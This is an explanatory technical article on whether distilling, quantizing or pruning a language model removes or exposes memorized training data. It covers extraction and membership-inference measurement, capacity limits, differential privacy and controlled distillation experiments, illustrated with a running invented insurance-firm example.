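# Does compressing or distilling a language model remove or expose memorized training data?

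## Memorization, compression and how leakage is measured

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can also memorize some of its training text, which means it can reproduce that text word for word. This is a privacy problem when the text contains personal records, and a copyright problem when it comes from books or articles. Most developers compress a model before releasing it, because a smaller model costs less to run. They may train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or remove parts of the network (pruning).

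Suppose an insurance firm trains a model on 10,000 customer letters and keeps it in-house, but ships a small distilled version, or a version cut to 4 bits per weight, and tells customers that the letters are gone. The claim could be true, because a smaller file has less room for letters, though how much less is a separate question, and a distilled model may never have processed any of them. Its truth depends on what the compression procedure did with the letters, and whether anyone can tell depends on which leak they measure and which model they use for comparison.

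### Verbatim extraction

The most direct test checks whether the model reproduces a training passage word for word. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of the next 50, then gives the model the prefix. The model continues it under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. If all 50 generated tokens match the suffix, the passage counts as extractable. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out this definition; in its data, 50 tokens came to about 25 words. If the firm tests all 10,000 letters and the model reproduces the suffix for 30 of them, the extraction rate is 0.3%. Lengths vary between studies. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026), for example, uses a prefix and suffix of 32 tokens each.

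The suffix has to be long, because a capable model can complete a short, predictable phrase that it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect with OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

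A passage that fails the test may still be recoverable, since a single changed comma breaks an exact match. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits per suffix, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. Greedy decoding also misses text that is likely but not the most likely. If the model produces a suffix with probability p on each random draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A suffix with a 1% chance per draw can fail the greedy test every time, yet it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 draws.

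Models can also reproduce training text in response to other prompts an ordinary user might type. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports copied spans of 50 tokens or more in outputs that followed a generic request or no prompt. Tests for copied spans don't detect paraphrase. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on reworded versions of synthetic biographies, so that no fixed string repeated. The models still supplied the personal details when the prompt used new wording. A low extraction rate is therefore a lower bound on what a model can disclose.

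### Membership inference

A second kind of attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, rather than to recover its text. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on training text, so the attacker guesses that the records with the lowest loss were in the training data.

Two numbers summarize how well such an attack works. The first is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores above a randomly chosen outside record. If two training letters score 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside letters score 0.6 and 0.2, the training letter scores higher in three of the four possible pairings. The AUC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

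The second is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags, for example, 1% of records outside the training data (10 out of 1,000), then counts how many training records it correctly flags. If it flags 30 out of 1,000, the true-positive rate is 3%, three times what guessing would achieve.

Average measures of an attack's success, such as accuracy and AUC, can differ sharply from its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of training and outside images, but identified no training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The opposite case is worse for the people concerned. An attack that identifies 1% of the training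 records with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUC of only 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though the people in that 1% have lost their privacy completely.

Loss alone is a crude score because some text is easy for any model to predict. A standard disclaimer has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. To correct for this, the attacker trains many shadow models of the same design as the released model, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that any given record is in the training data of about half of them. Suppose a letter's loss averages 2.0 in the shadow models trained with it and 2.6 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the released model has a loss of 2.1 on that letter, the value is about twenty times as likely under the first group's bell curve as under the second's, and the attacker concludes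 that the letter was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, uses this comparison and remains one of the strongest attacks available.

LiRA also takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run it at a realistic scale. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained for one pass over a training set of the usual size. It rose to about 0.8 on a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes.

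The same experiment shows why membership inference and extraction need separate measurements. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 of which were. None had a meaningful probability of being extracted, and even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts. Sasi argues that extraction is therefore the measure to track in a compressed model, since confirming that a document was in the training data reveals much less than reproducing it. That seems right for books and phone numbers, but it is less convincing where membership in the dataset is itself the secret. If a clinic trains a model only on the files of its HIV patients, an attacker who confirms that a person's file was among them learns the diagnosis.

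### Canaries

Both tests need known training records, and with real records it can be hard to tell memorization from lucky prediction. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, solved this by adding invented records, which they called canaries, to the training data, such as "The random number is 281265017". General knowledge of English doesn't help predict that number, so a model that assigns it a higher probability than other numbers must have learned it in training.

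Their measure, exposure, captures that preference even when the model would not print the number. The tester lists every value the secret could have taken, ranks them by the probability the model assigns, and computes

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the true code ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would give. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is 6.6 bits, and if it ranks first, 13.3 bits, the maximum. Greedy decoding may not produce even a code that ranks first, so testers report recovery separately.

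Canary readings depend on how the tester plants the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on data that contained some canaries twice and others up to 64 times. The canaries that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure, but when every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to the level of chance. Placing canaries late in training also raised the readings. If a firm plants a few canaries and finds nothing, that result applies only to that arrangement and doesn't show that its real letters are safe.

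### What raises memorization

Larger models memorize more. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) found that memorization rose roughly log-linearly with parameter count in six model families, although rates differed as much as a hundredfold between families. Repetition also has a strong effect. In the largest model Wei and colleagues studied, a loss attack's AUC rose from about 0.54 on book passages that appeared once to nearly 1.0 on those that appeared 64 times. Longer prompts extract more memorized text. When Carlini and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens, the extractable share of their test set, which deliberately over-represented repeated text, rose from 33% to 65%.

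Developers can also train models not to recite their training data. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with a loss function meant to prevent recitation. It found no verbatim memorization of passages repeated up to 128 times, even with prefixes of 5,000 tokens. Compressing such a model would leave little memorized text to remove.

### Distillation, quantization and pruning

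Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a teacher model. In soft distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token at each position in a text. The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_teacher · log(P_teacher / P_student), summed over the vocabulary, which is zero when the two distributions agree. If the teacher gives "Leeds" 70% and "York" 20% after "The claimant lives in", the student is trained to match both figures. In hard distillation, also called sequence-level distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generates, so if the teacher writes "Leeds", the student gets that word without the probabilities. The privacy risk depends heavily on where the text comes from. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for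 Language Models*, distilled on the same million examples that had trained the teacher. Their soft version trains the student directly on those examples, while their hard version uses the first 50 tokens of each, followed by the teacher's continuation. Other developers distil on text the teacher never trained on, in which case the private records can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs.

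Quantization stores a network's weights at lower precision without changing the network's structure. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values; 4 bits allow 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, plus a little for the scaling factors that map each small group of weights onto its 16 levels. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest level and needs no data. More careful methods, such as GPTQ, run a small text sample called the calibration corpus through the model and choose the rounding that changes its computations least. These post-training methods do not train the model further on the private records, but a developer who draws the calibration corpus from those records does use them again. Quantization adds a small error to every weight involved in producing a memorized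 record.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem unimportant. The finest-grained form sets individual weights to zero, often those already closest to zero. Coarser forms delete whole attention heads (the units that draw information from earlier tokens) or entire layers, which saves more computation on ordinary hardware. Removing a large share of a network damages it, so developers often retrain what remains. This retraining can affect privacy more than the pruning itself, because if the retraining text includes the private letters, the model is trained on them again, late in the process.

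### Three comparisons

A leakage figure for a compressed model means little without a second model to compare it with, and the choice of that model determines what the comparison measures. The numbers in this example are invented. The insurance firm distils a student from its in-house teacher and runs the 50-token extraction test on all 10,000 letters.

| The student's counterpart | Letters the counterpart completes | Letters the student completes | Result for the student |
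|---|---|---|---|
| Its source, the teacher | 300 | 40 | 87% fewer |
| A same-size baseline, trained directly on the letters | 100 | 40 | 60% fewer |
| A same-size model trained without the letters | 2 | 40 | 20 times as many |

By comparing the student with the teacher, the firm can learn whether shipping the student would expose fewer letters, but not why. A model damaged beyond use reproduces none of its training data, so Sasi tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, alongside extraction at every bit width. The student's size could also explain the difference, since a small model would have memorized less in any case.

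The same-size baseline controls for model size. In the study by Borkar and colleagues, the baseline has 1.4 billion parameters, like the student, and is trained on the same examples without a teacher. If the student reproduces less training text than the baseline, distillation itself has reduced memorization. But a student with a lower total can still have inherited memorization, meaning that it completes some texts that the teacher completes and the baseline does not. Suppose 10 of the student's 40 letters are of this kind. Those ten customers would have been better off if the firm had trained the small model directly. Quantization leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so studies of it mostly compare the 4-bit model with its full-precision source.

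Only the last row shows whether the letters are gone. Two letters are so formulaic that a model trained without them still completes them. The student can reproduce the other 38 because the firm trained on them. If the firm reported only the first two rows, it would accurately describe a large reduction but omit that its released model still reproduces the letters of 38 customers.

Membership inference can follow the same pattern. An attack might reach an AUC of 0.75 on the teacher, 0.65 on the baseline and 0.58 on the student. It would score 0.5 on a model trained without the letters if the outside records were fairly chosen, but such records are hard to find.

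Few developers train a second model for this comparison, but Wei and colleagues released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters that differ only in whether the training data contained a set of planted texts. A cheaper option is to use an existing model of similar size trained on different data. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 this way. It completed about 6% of their test passages, mostly number sequences and repeated phrases, while a similar-sized model trained on the corpus the passages came from completed 40%. Without a second model, a tester can compare the private records with similar text written after training ended, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

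For a distilled model, the counterpart's teacher must also have trained without the letters. A student distilled from the in-house model on public text has never processed a customer's letter, but its teacher has. If that student were the counterpart, any information about the letters passed on through the teacher's outputs would appear in both models and cancel out in the comparison.

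## What a compressed model can hold in principle

There are theoretical limits on what a compressed model can reveal, whatever test anyone runs on it. Some are relative to the original model, others depend on the compressed model's size, and the strongest depends on how the developer trained it.

### The data processing inequality

An attacker who has the full weights of the insurance firm's large model and knows how the firm compressed it can run the same compression and attack the resulting small model. The best attack on the large model is therefore at least as good as the best attack on the small one. This argument fails if the compression used something the attacker lacks, such as the customer letters.

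Information theorists call this result the data processing inequality. They state it in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If the firm computes the large model from the letters, and the small model from the large one alone, then

I(letters; small model) ≤ I(letters; large model).

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply this to distillation in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. When the student learns only from the teacher's answers on unrelated data, no attack on the student can do better than the best attack on the teacher.

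Suppose a membership attack correctly classifies 90% of the letters in an equal mix of training and outside letters, and compression flips its verdict at random 20% of the time. A verdict is now right if it was right and did not flip (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if it was wrong and did flip (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so accuracy falls to 74%. The verdict's information about membership drops from 0.53 to 0.17 bits, and the attacker cannot recover the lost information because nothing marks which verdicts flipped.

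The inequality does not guarantee any such drop, because a compression that loses nothing also satisfies it. A strong data processing inequality does guarantee a loss, because it caps the remaining information at the original amount times a factor below 1. For a 20% random flip the factor is (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so at most 0.19 of the original 0.53 bits could survive. But a compression ratio does not supply such a factor, and Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, note that mathematicians know these factors for relatively few random processes.

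The attacks people run are also weaker than the best possible attack. An attack that uses a loss threshold or a 50-token prompt draws on only part of the information in the weights, so it may work better on the compressed model than on its source. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student could make a leak easier to find but cannot add to it. A failed attack on the teacher is therefore weak evidence that the student is safe.

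The inequality is also little help when the source model was private and the small model is public. If the firm kept its teacher in-house, outsiders could learn nothing from it. Once the firm publishes the student, outsiders can attack it, and the inequality limits what they can learn only to what the teacher holds. If the teacher completes 300 letters, a public student could complete the same 300 without violating the inequality.

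### Which procedures use the private data again

Whether the inequality applies depends on what text the compression procedure uses. The table below includes quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains the model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

| Procedure | Text it runs on | Does the inequality apply? |
|---|---|---|
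| Rounding each weight to the nearest level | None | Yes |
| Pruning the smallest weights, without retraining | None | Yes |
| Distillation on public text | Public text | Yes |
| Rounding with a calibration corpus | A small sample | Only if the sample has no private records |
| Quantization-aware training | Usually training data | Not if it includes private records |
| Retraining after pruning | Usually training data | Not if it includes private records |
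| Distillation on the teacher's training text | The private records | No |

A compressed model can reveal more about private training data than the original model did if compression also uses that data. *Differentially Private Model Compression* (Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) observes that the most widely used forms of distillation and pruning run on the private dataset.

Private data can also enter a model through the choice of which version or which weights to keep. If the firm makes twenty pruned versions and ships the one that scores best on the customer letters, it has used the letters again, but a choice among twenty options carries at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits. By contrast, if a developer removes half of 100 million weights, the pattern of which weights survive can hold nearly 100 million bits. In one of their methods, Mireshghallah and colleagues prune a model during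 training on private data and then reset every surviving weight to its public, pre-trained value. The pattern still depends on the private data, so they protect the pruning step as well.

### How much fits in a small model

A model's size separately limits how much it can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-style models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so anything the model retains about it is memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized a sequence gives it a higher probability, so the sequence can be encoded in fewer bits with the model's help. The total number of bits saved across the dataset rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per model parameter. Training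 does not find the best possible weights, so the true capacity may be higher.

At that rate, a student with 1.4 billion parameters, the size Borkar and colleagues used, could store about 5 billion bits, or 630 megabytes. If each of the firm's 10,000 letters has 2,000 characters, the full set takes up 20 megabytes as plain text, or about 3% of the student's capacity.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts in synthetic biographies that the model saw 1,000 times. For facts seen only 100 times, the figure is 1 bit, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) notes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits in a test with random labels. Even at 0.78 bits, the student would have room for 137 megabytes. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter in an adapter,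 a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 1,250 of the letters.

A language model doesn't have the capacity to remember everything in a very large corpus. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000. In their experiments on carefully deduplicated text, models with enough training data completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. These findings are reassuring about the average passage in a huge, clean corpus, but they are weak evidence about a passage that appears 64 times or 10,000 letters that a firm uses for fine-tuning.

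Even a small model has room to memorize private details about any one person. A random nine-digit policy number takes 30 bits, the capacity of about eight parameters. Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, requires the model to retain even less. Morris and colleagues found cases where an attack based on the model's loss separated training text from other text almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5), while the extraction rate was zero.

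A model may need to retain information about its training examples to be accurate. Feldman and colleagues analysed a learner that must recognise members of a group after seeing only n of them, each described by d numbers. They proved that any learner that does clearly better than guessing must retain on the order of d/n bits about those particular examples, on top of what it learns about the group. The proof holds however the final model is produced from the data, including by training a teacher and then distilling it into a student. Suppose the firm has only one letter about a rare type of claim. If the student handles such claims as well as the teacher, it has probably kept some information about that letter. However, the theorem concerns simple classification problems, and the retained information need not be text that anyone can extract.

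### Why capacity does not predict the effect of rounding

At 4 bits per weight, the 1.4-billion-parameter student takes up 5.6 billion bits, which is more than the 5 billion it could have memorized. By this arithmetic, everything it memorized would still fit, but these figures may not reliably predict what quantization destroys.

Experiments contradict this. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits left their models' capacity almost unchanged, while rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, found a much steeper loss at 4 bits in models with about 25 million parameters, also trained on synthetic biographies. These models stored about 1.7 bits per parameter at full precision and nearly as much after 8-bit rounding, but only 0.12 to 0.17 after 4-bit rounding by any of four methods. However, a model trained in 4 bits from the start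 stored 1.0 bits per parameter.

Weights stored in 4 bits can hold far more facts than remain after a finished model is rounded to 4 bits. Training can encode facts in a way that suits the 16 values each weight can take. Rounding a finished model changes weights whose small differences already encode facts, and how many facts are lost depends on how much those differences matter.

These results don't show that 4-bit rounding makes a model safe. The measure averages over all the invented people, so very bad predictions for some can cancel out good predictions for others. The score could therefore be near zero even if the model still had a few biographies well memorized. The small models were also trained on more facts than they could store. A larger model with spare capacity might retain a much-repeated letter more robustly.

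### Differential privacy

None of these limits protects a particular customer. Differential privacy does, because it restricts how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. As Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, set out the definition, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

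P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

Adding or removing one letter cannot multiply the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers usually train such models with DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that caps each example's influence on every update and then adds random noise.

The guarantee survives post-processing, which is any later computation that does not use the private data. If the firm trains its model with ε = 2 and then rounds the weights to 4 bits, the 4-bit model also has ε = 2. If the firm retrains on the letters after pruning, it must do that privately as well, and the second round adds to the total ε. Unlike the data processing inequality, the guarantee limits how much can leak, so it is still useful when the source was never public.

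For membership inference, the definition implies that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

A related limit applies when δ is zero. According to *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), an attacker who starts at even odds can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that a record was in the training data. The table gives both limits, ignoring δ. The two largest values of ε come from published work on private compression.

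| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4.25 | 70% | 98.6% |
| 9.83 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, e^ε times 1% is far above 100%, so the formula gives no limit. *UniAud* (2025) lists a companion inequality that still applies, but it also allows a nearly perfect attack. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than these worst-case bounds allow, but a developer who counts on that is relying on measurements rather than the guarantee.

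A large ε can still protect long secrets from extraction. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) analyses an attacker who can prompt the model as often as they like. If the attacker could guess a secret with probability κ without the model, access to the model raises that to at most e^ε · κ when δ = 0. At ε = 9.83, this bound gives no useful protection to a random four-digit code, where κ is 1 in 10,000. For a random nine-digit policy number, the chance of success stays below 0.002% per guess. The protection covers one record at a time, so if ten letters contain the same number, the effective ε can be up to ten times as large.

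### Distillation inside the guarantee

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known way to combine distillation with differential privacy. As *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) describes it, the developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on the label for each item in a public dataset, the developer adds random noise to the vote counts, and the student trains on the public items with the winning labels. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) specifies that each person's data must be in only one part.

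Suppose the firm divides its 10,000 letters among 250 teacher models and uses each model to predict whether a public letter describes a fraudulent claim. If 200 vote yes and 50 vote no, removing one customer's letters changes at most one vote. Noise of around 20 votes hides that change but will almost never overturn a lead of 150. The student trains only on public letters and noisy labels, so the guarantee holds regardless of its size or training time.

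PATE requires the firm to train 250 models on 40 letters each, and every vote uses up some of the privacy budget. The firm also needs public text from a similar domain, as *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) points out. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a later version gives the same protection with less noise. Mireshghallah and colleagues nevertheless decided against PATE for compression because earlier work had found that it performed worse than DP-SGD on complex datasets. PATE is also awkward to use for text generation, since each token is a vote among tens of thousands of options.

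Wang, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Private Model Compression via Knowledge Distillation*, objected that PATE passes on only the winning label, which makes it inefficient for compression. They used a single large image classifier as the teacher and trained the student only on public images. They did not think this separation was enough to prove privacy ("Mere intuition, however, is not sufficient"), so they also capped the teacher's training signal and added noise to it. On a standard set of house-number photographs, the student was 20 times smaller and lost 0.97% in accuracy. This result required an ε of 9.83, at which the membership bound is too loose to be informative.

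Distilling a language model on private records with DP-SGD does not make the student private if the teacher was trained on the same records without protection. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that each of the teacher's predictions depends on the whole dataset, so capping the influence of each training example on the student does not limit the information it receives through those predictions. Their method, DPKD, therefore trains both teacher and student with DP-SGD and divides the privacy budget between them.

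They tested it on BERT, an older language model, using four language-understanding tasks and keeping the privacy parameter ε below 4.25. The full 12-layer model averaged 85.2%. A six-layer student that started from the teacher's layers reached 80.3% with distillation and 80.0% when trained privately without it, so distillation added almost nothing. Pruning half the weights during private training worked better, averaging 83.5%.

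Distillation contributes more in a recent method for text generation. In *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026), the student writes its own continuations of private prompts during training. A frozen teacher supplies next-token probabilities for those continuations, and the student learns from these probabilities with DP-SGD. With an 82-million-parameter student and ε = 2, perplexity on Yelp reviews (lower is better) was 41.7, compared with 48.1 for private training without a teacher and 44.2 for DistilDP, an earlier method. The student is still much worse than a privately trained model of the teacher's size, 774 million parameters, which scored 26.8 even at the stricter ε = 1.

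The insurance firm could not use DP-OPD with its own teacher, because the method assumes that the teacher is public or never trained on the private records, and the firm's teacher was trained on the letters. The firm could use DistilDP, which trains the teacher with DP-SGD, uses it to generate synthetic text and trains the student on that text. The last two steps count as post-processing, but the firm would still have to pay to train its large model with DP-SGD.

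A differential privacy guarantee also depends on correct code. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations that weakened the stated protection. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating software vendors' differential privacy claims. An outsider can sometimes disprove a claim by attacking the model. If the firm advertises ε = 2 with a negligible δ, and an attack reliably identifies 15% of the training letters at a 1% false-positive rate, the claim is false, because ε = 2 allows at most 7.4% at that rate.

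## Distilling on the text the teacher was trained on

When a developer distils on the teacher's own training text without differential privacy, only experiments can show how much of that text the student recites. In the most closely controlled experiment on language models, students recited less than half as much training text as same-size baselines, but in a study of translation models, students recited more than their baselines.

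### Soft distillation

Borkar and colleagues ran the controlled experiment on a million passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The teacher was Pythia 12B, a research model with 12 billion parameters, and the student and the same-size baseline both started from Pythia 1.4B. All three models had finished their general training before training on the passages, so the setup resembles the insurance firm training an existing model further on its customer letters.

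The baseline learned from the passages alone, using the standard cross-entropy loss. At each position this loss is −log P(actual next token), so it keeps falling until the model gives that token all of the probability. The student processed the same passages, but its loss measured how far its predictions were from the teacher's. Up to a constant factor, it is

loss = Σ KL(softened teacher distribution ‖ softened student distribution),

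summed over the positions in the passage. Softening raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives "Leeds" 96% and four other towns 1% each. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2, "Leeds" falls to 71% and each of the other towns rises to 7%, so the student gets a much stronger signal about the alternatives.

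On the 50-token test, the teacher completed 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%, or 706 passages. Distillation cut recitation by 59% relative to the baseline. Worse language modeling does not explain the drop, because when the team repeated the experiment on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the student had a perplexity of 15.4 (lower is better), compared with 16.3 for the baseline and 14.5 for the teacher.

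The student also reproduced fewer passages than the baseline when the test was changed. The baseline produced close but inexact matches for 1,104 passages and the student for 502. With prefixes and suffixes of 100 tokens, the baseline completed 630 passages and the student 316. The team also found reductions in two other open model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, and reported an overall reduction of more than 50%.

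An early experiment suggests that the effect is not limited to fine-tuning. Every Pythia model is trained on the same text in the same order. This allowed Borkar and colleagues to take a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia partway through its original training and distil it on the next million or so examples, with Pythia 12B as the teacher and T = 2. The baseline was the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model at the end of the same stretch. The teacher completed 1.57% of the examples, the baseline 0.27% and the student 0.06%, even though the student went through them five times.

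### Which passages the student recites

Of the 706 passages that the student reproduced, the teacher and the baseline also reproduced 676 (95.7%), which Borkar and colleagues call easy to memorize. The student inherited only 18 (less than 1%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher reproduced but the baseline did not.

The easy passages tend to be repetitive. They shrink a lot under zlib, a file-compression program, and the baseline predicts them easily. The insurance firm's standard disclaimer would fit this description much better than a customer's account of an accident.

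Inherited passages made up 2.5% of what the Pythia student reproduced from FineWeb, but 9% when the team used Wikitext. On FineWeb, the share was 13% for an OLMo-2 student with 1 billion parameters and 27% for a Qwen-3 student with 1.7 billion. If the firm's student reproduced 40 letters and had the same inherited share as the Qwen-3 student, about 11 of those customers would have been safer with a small model trained directly on the letters. The mix also differed in the early experiment on original training, where only 361 of the student's 638 reproduced examples were easy ones, and 92 were examples that neither the teacher nor the baseline reproduced.

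Because the easy passages have a clear profile, a developer can largely predict what a student will recite before training it. Borkar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression classifier to the 706 recited passages and three times as many others, holding back 30% for testing. Its features were the compressed size of the passage, the teacher's perplexity, the baseline's perplexity and the divergence between those two models. Over 100 random draws, it found every recited passage in the test set, and 99.2% of the passages it flagged had been recited. A version with only the compressed size and the teacher's perplexity did just as well, so a developer doesn't need to train a baseline to make the prediction.

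That precision depends on the test set, in which one passage in four was recited. In the full million passages, the proportion is about one in 1,400. At the same error rate, the four-feature classifier would flag roughly 2,800 harmless passages along with the 706 recited ones. A developer who only wants to delete risky text can accept this, since it would lose about 0.35% of the data. The larger difficulty is that the classifier was trained using a student that already existed, so the firm would need a trial distillation, or a classifier fitted to similar data, before it could screen its own letters.

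The team also removed the 706 passages that the first student had reproduced and distilled a new student from the same teacher on the rest. The new student reproduced four passages, none of which the first student had reproduced. Since the deletion list came from the first student's output and not from the classifier, this is the result a developer could expect from a classifier that predicted perfectly. The teacher had still trained on the deleted passages, so the procedure makes only the student safer to release.

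### The entropy explanation

To find out why the student recites less, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline recited but the student did not. For the 50-token suffix of each passage they computed two quantities. One was the probability that each model gave to the true text. The other was the average Shannon entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the vocabulary,

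which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as it spreads the probability over more of them.

The teacher gave the true text high probability and had low entropy. The baseline also gave the true text high probability, but its entropy was clearly higher. The student's entropy was high too, and it gave the true text low probability. In an invented example where the passage continues with "Leeds", the teacher might give that word 96%. The baseline might give it 55% and spread the rest over dozens of towns, but greedy decoding would still print "Leeds". If the student gives "Leeds" 30% and "York" 35%, greedy decoding prints "York", and the output no longer matches the training text.

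Borkar and colleagues call the baseline's behaviour forced memorization. A model with 1.4 billion parameters lacks the capacity to learn these passages as the teacher does, but cross-entropy rewards only the probability it gives the exact next token, so training pushes it to fit text about which it remains uncertain. The distillation loss also rewards the student for matching the probabilities the teacher gives other tokens. When the student cannot be as certain as the teacher, it can learn a flatter distribution. On the passages it does recite, the student is about as confident as the teacher.

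This explanation fits the measurements but is incomplete. The teacher is nearly certain of each token in these 696 passages, so its soft targets are close to the hard targets that trained the baseline, and the distillation loss also penalizes a student for spreading probability over other tokens. A temperature above 1 reduces this problem by moving some of the target probability back to those tokens. Even then, a student with enough capacity would minimize the loss by matching the teacher's predictions exactly, including those that reproduce memorized text. The explanation therefore depends on the student being too small to do this. A developer who distils into a student nearly as large as the teacher has less reason to expect the same protection.

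### Hard distillation

Hard distillation can test this explanation because it uses no soft targets. The same team had the teacher continue each 50-token opening for another 206 tokens. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the resulting million texts, using the same cross-entropy loss, compute budget and learning rate as the baseline. Developers have to use hard distillation when they can see a teacher's text but not its probabilities, as with most commercial models.

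The hard-distilled student reproduced 0.07% of the original passages, the same share as the soft-distilled student. The soft-distilled student also reproduced about 70% of these passages. The hard-distilled student again outperformed the baseline, with 56.7% accuracy against 51.9% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

This rate is probably low because most of the original text never reached the student; soft targets cannot explain it. For more than 99% of the passages, the teacher wrote its own continuation, so the student was trained on only the first 50 tokens of the original. It could learn the original suffix from the roughly 3,300 passages that the teacher recited. The student recited about 720 of those, while a baseline with the same size and loss recited about 1,370. Training on the teacher's output therefore reduced recitation even where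 that output contained the original words. Repetition may be the cause. Boilerplate that recurs across the web appears deep inside many FineWeb passages, where the baseline encounters it repeatedly, but the hard-distilled student encounters it there only if the teacher reproduces it.

The hard-distilled student inherited 50 memorized passages from the teacher, compared with 18 for the soft-distilled student. The teacher also recited 80% of the 46 passages that the hard-distilled student recited but neither the soft-distilled student nor the baseline did.

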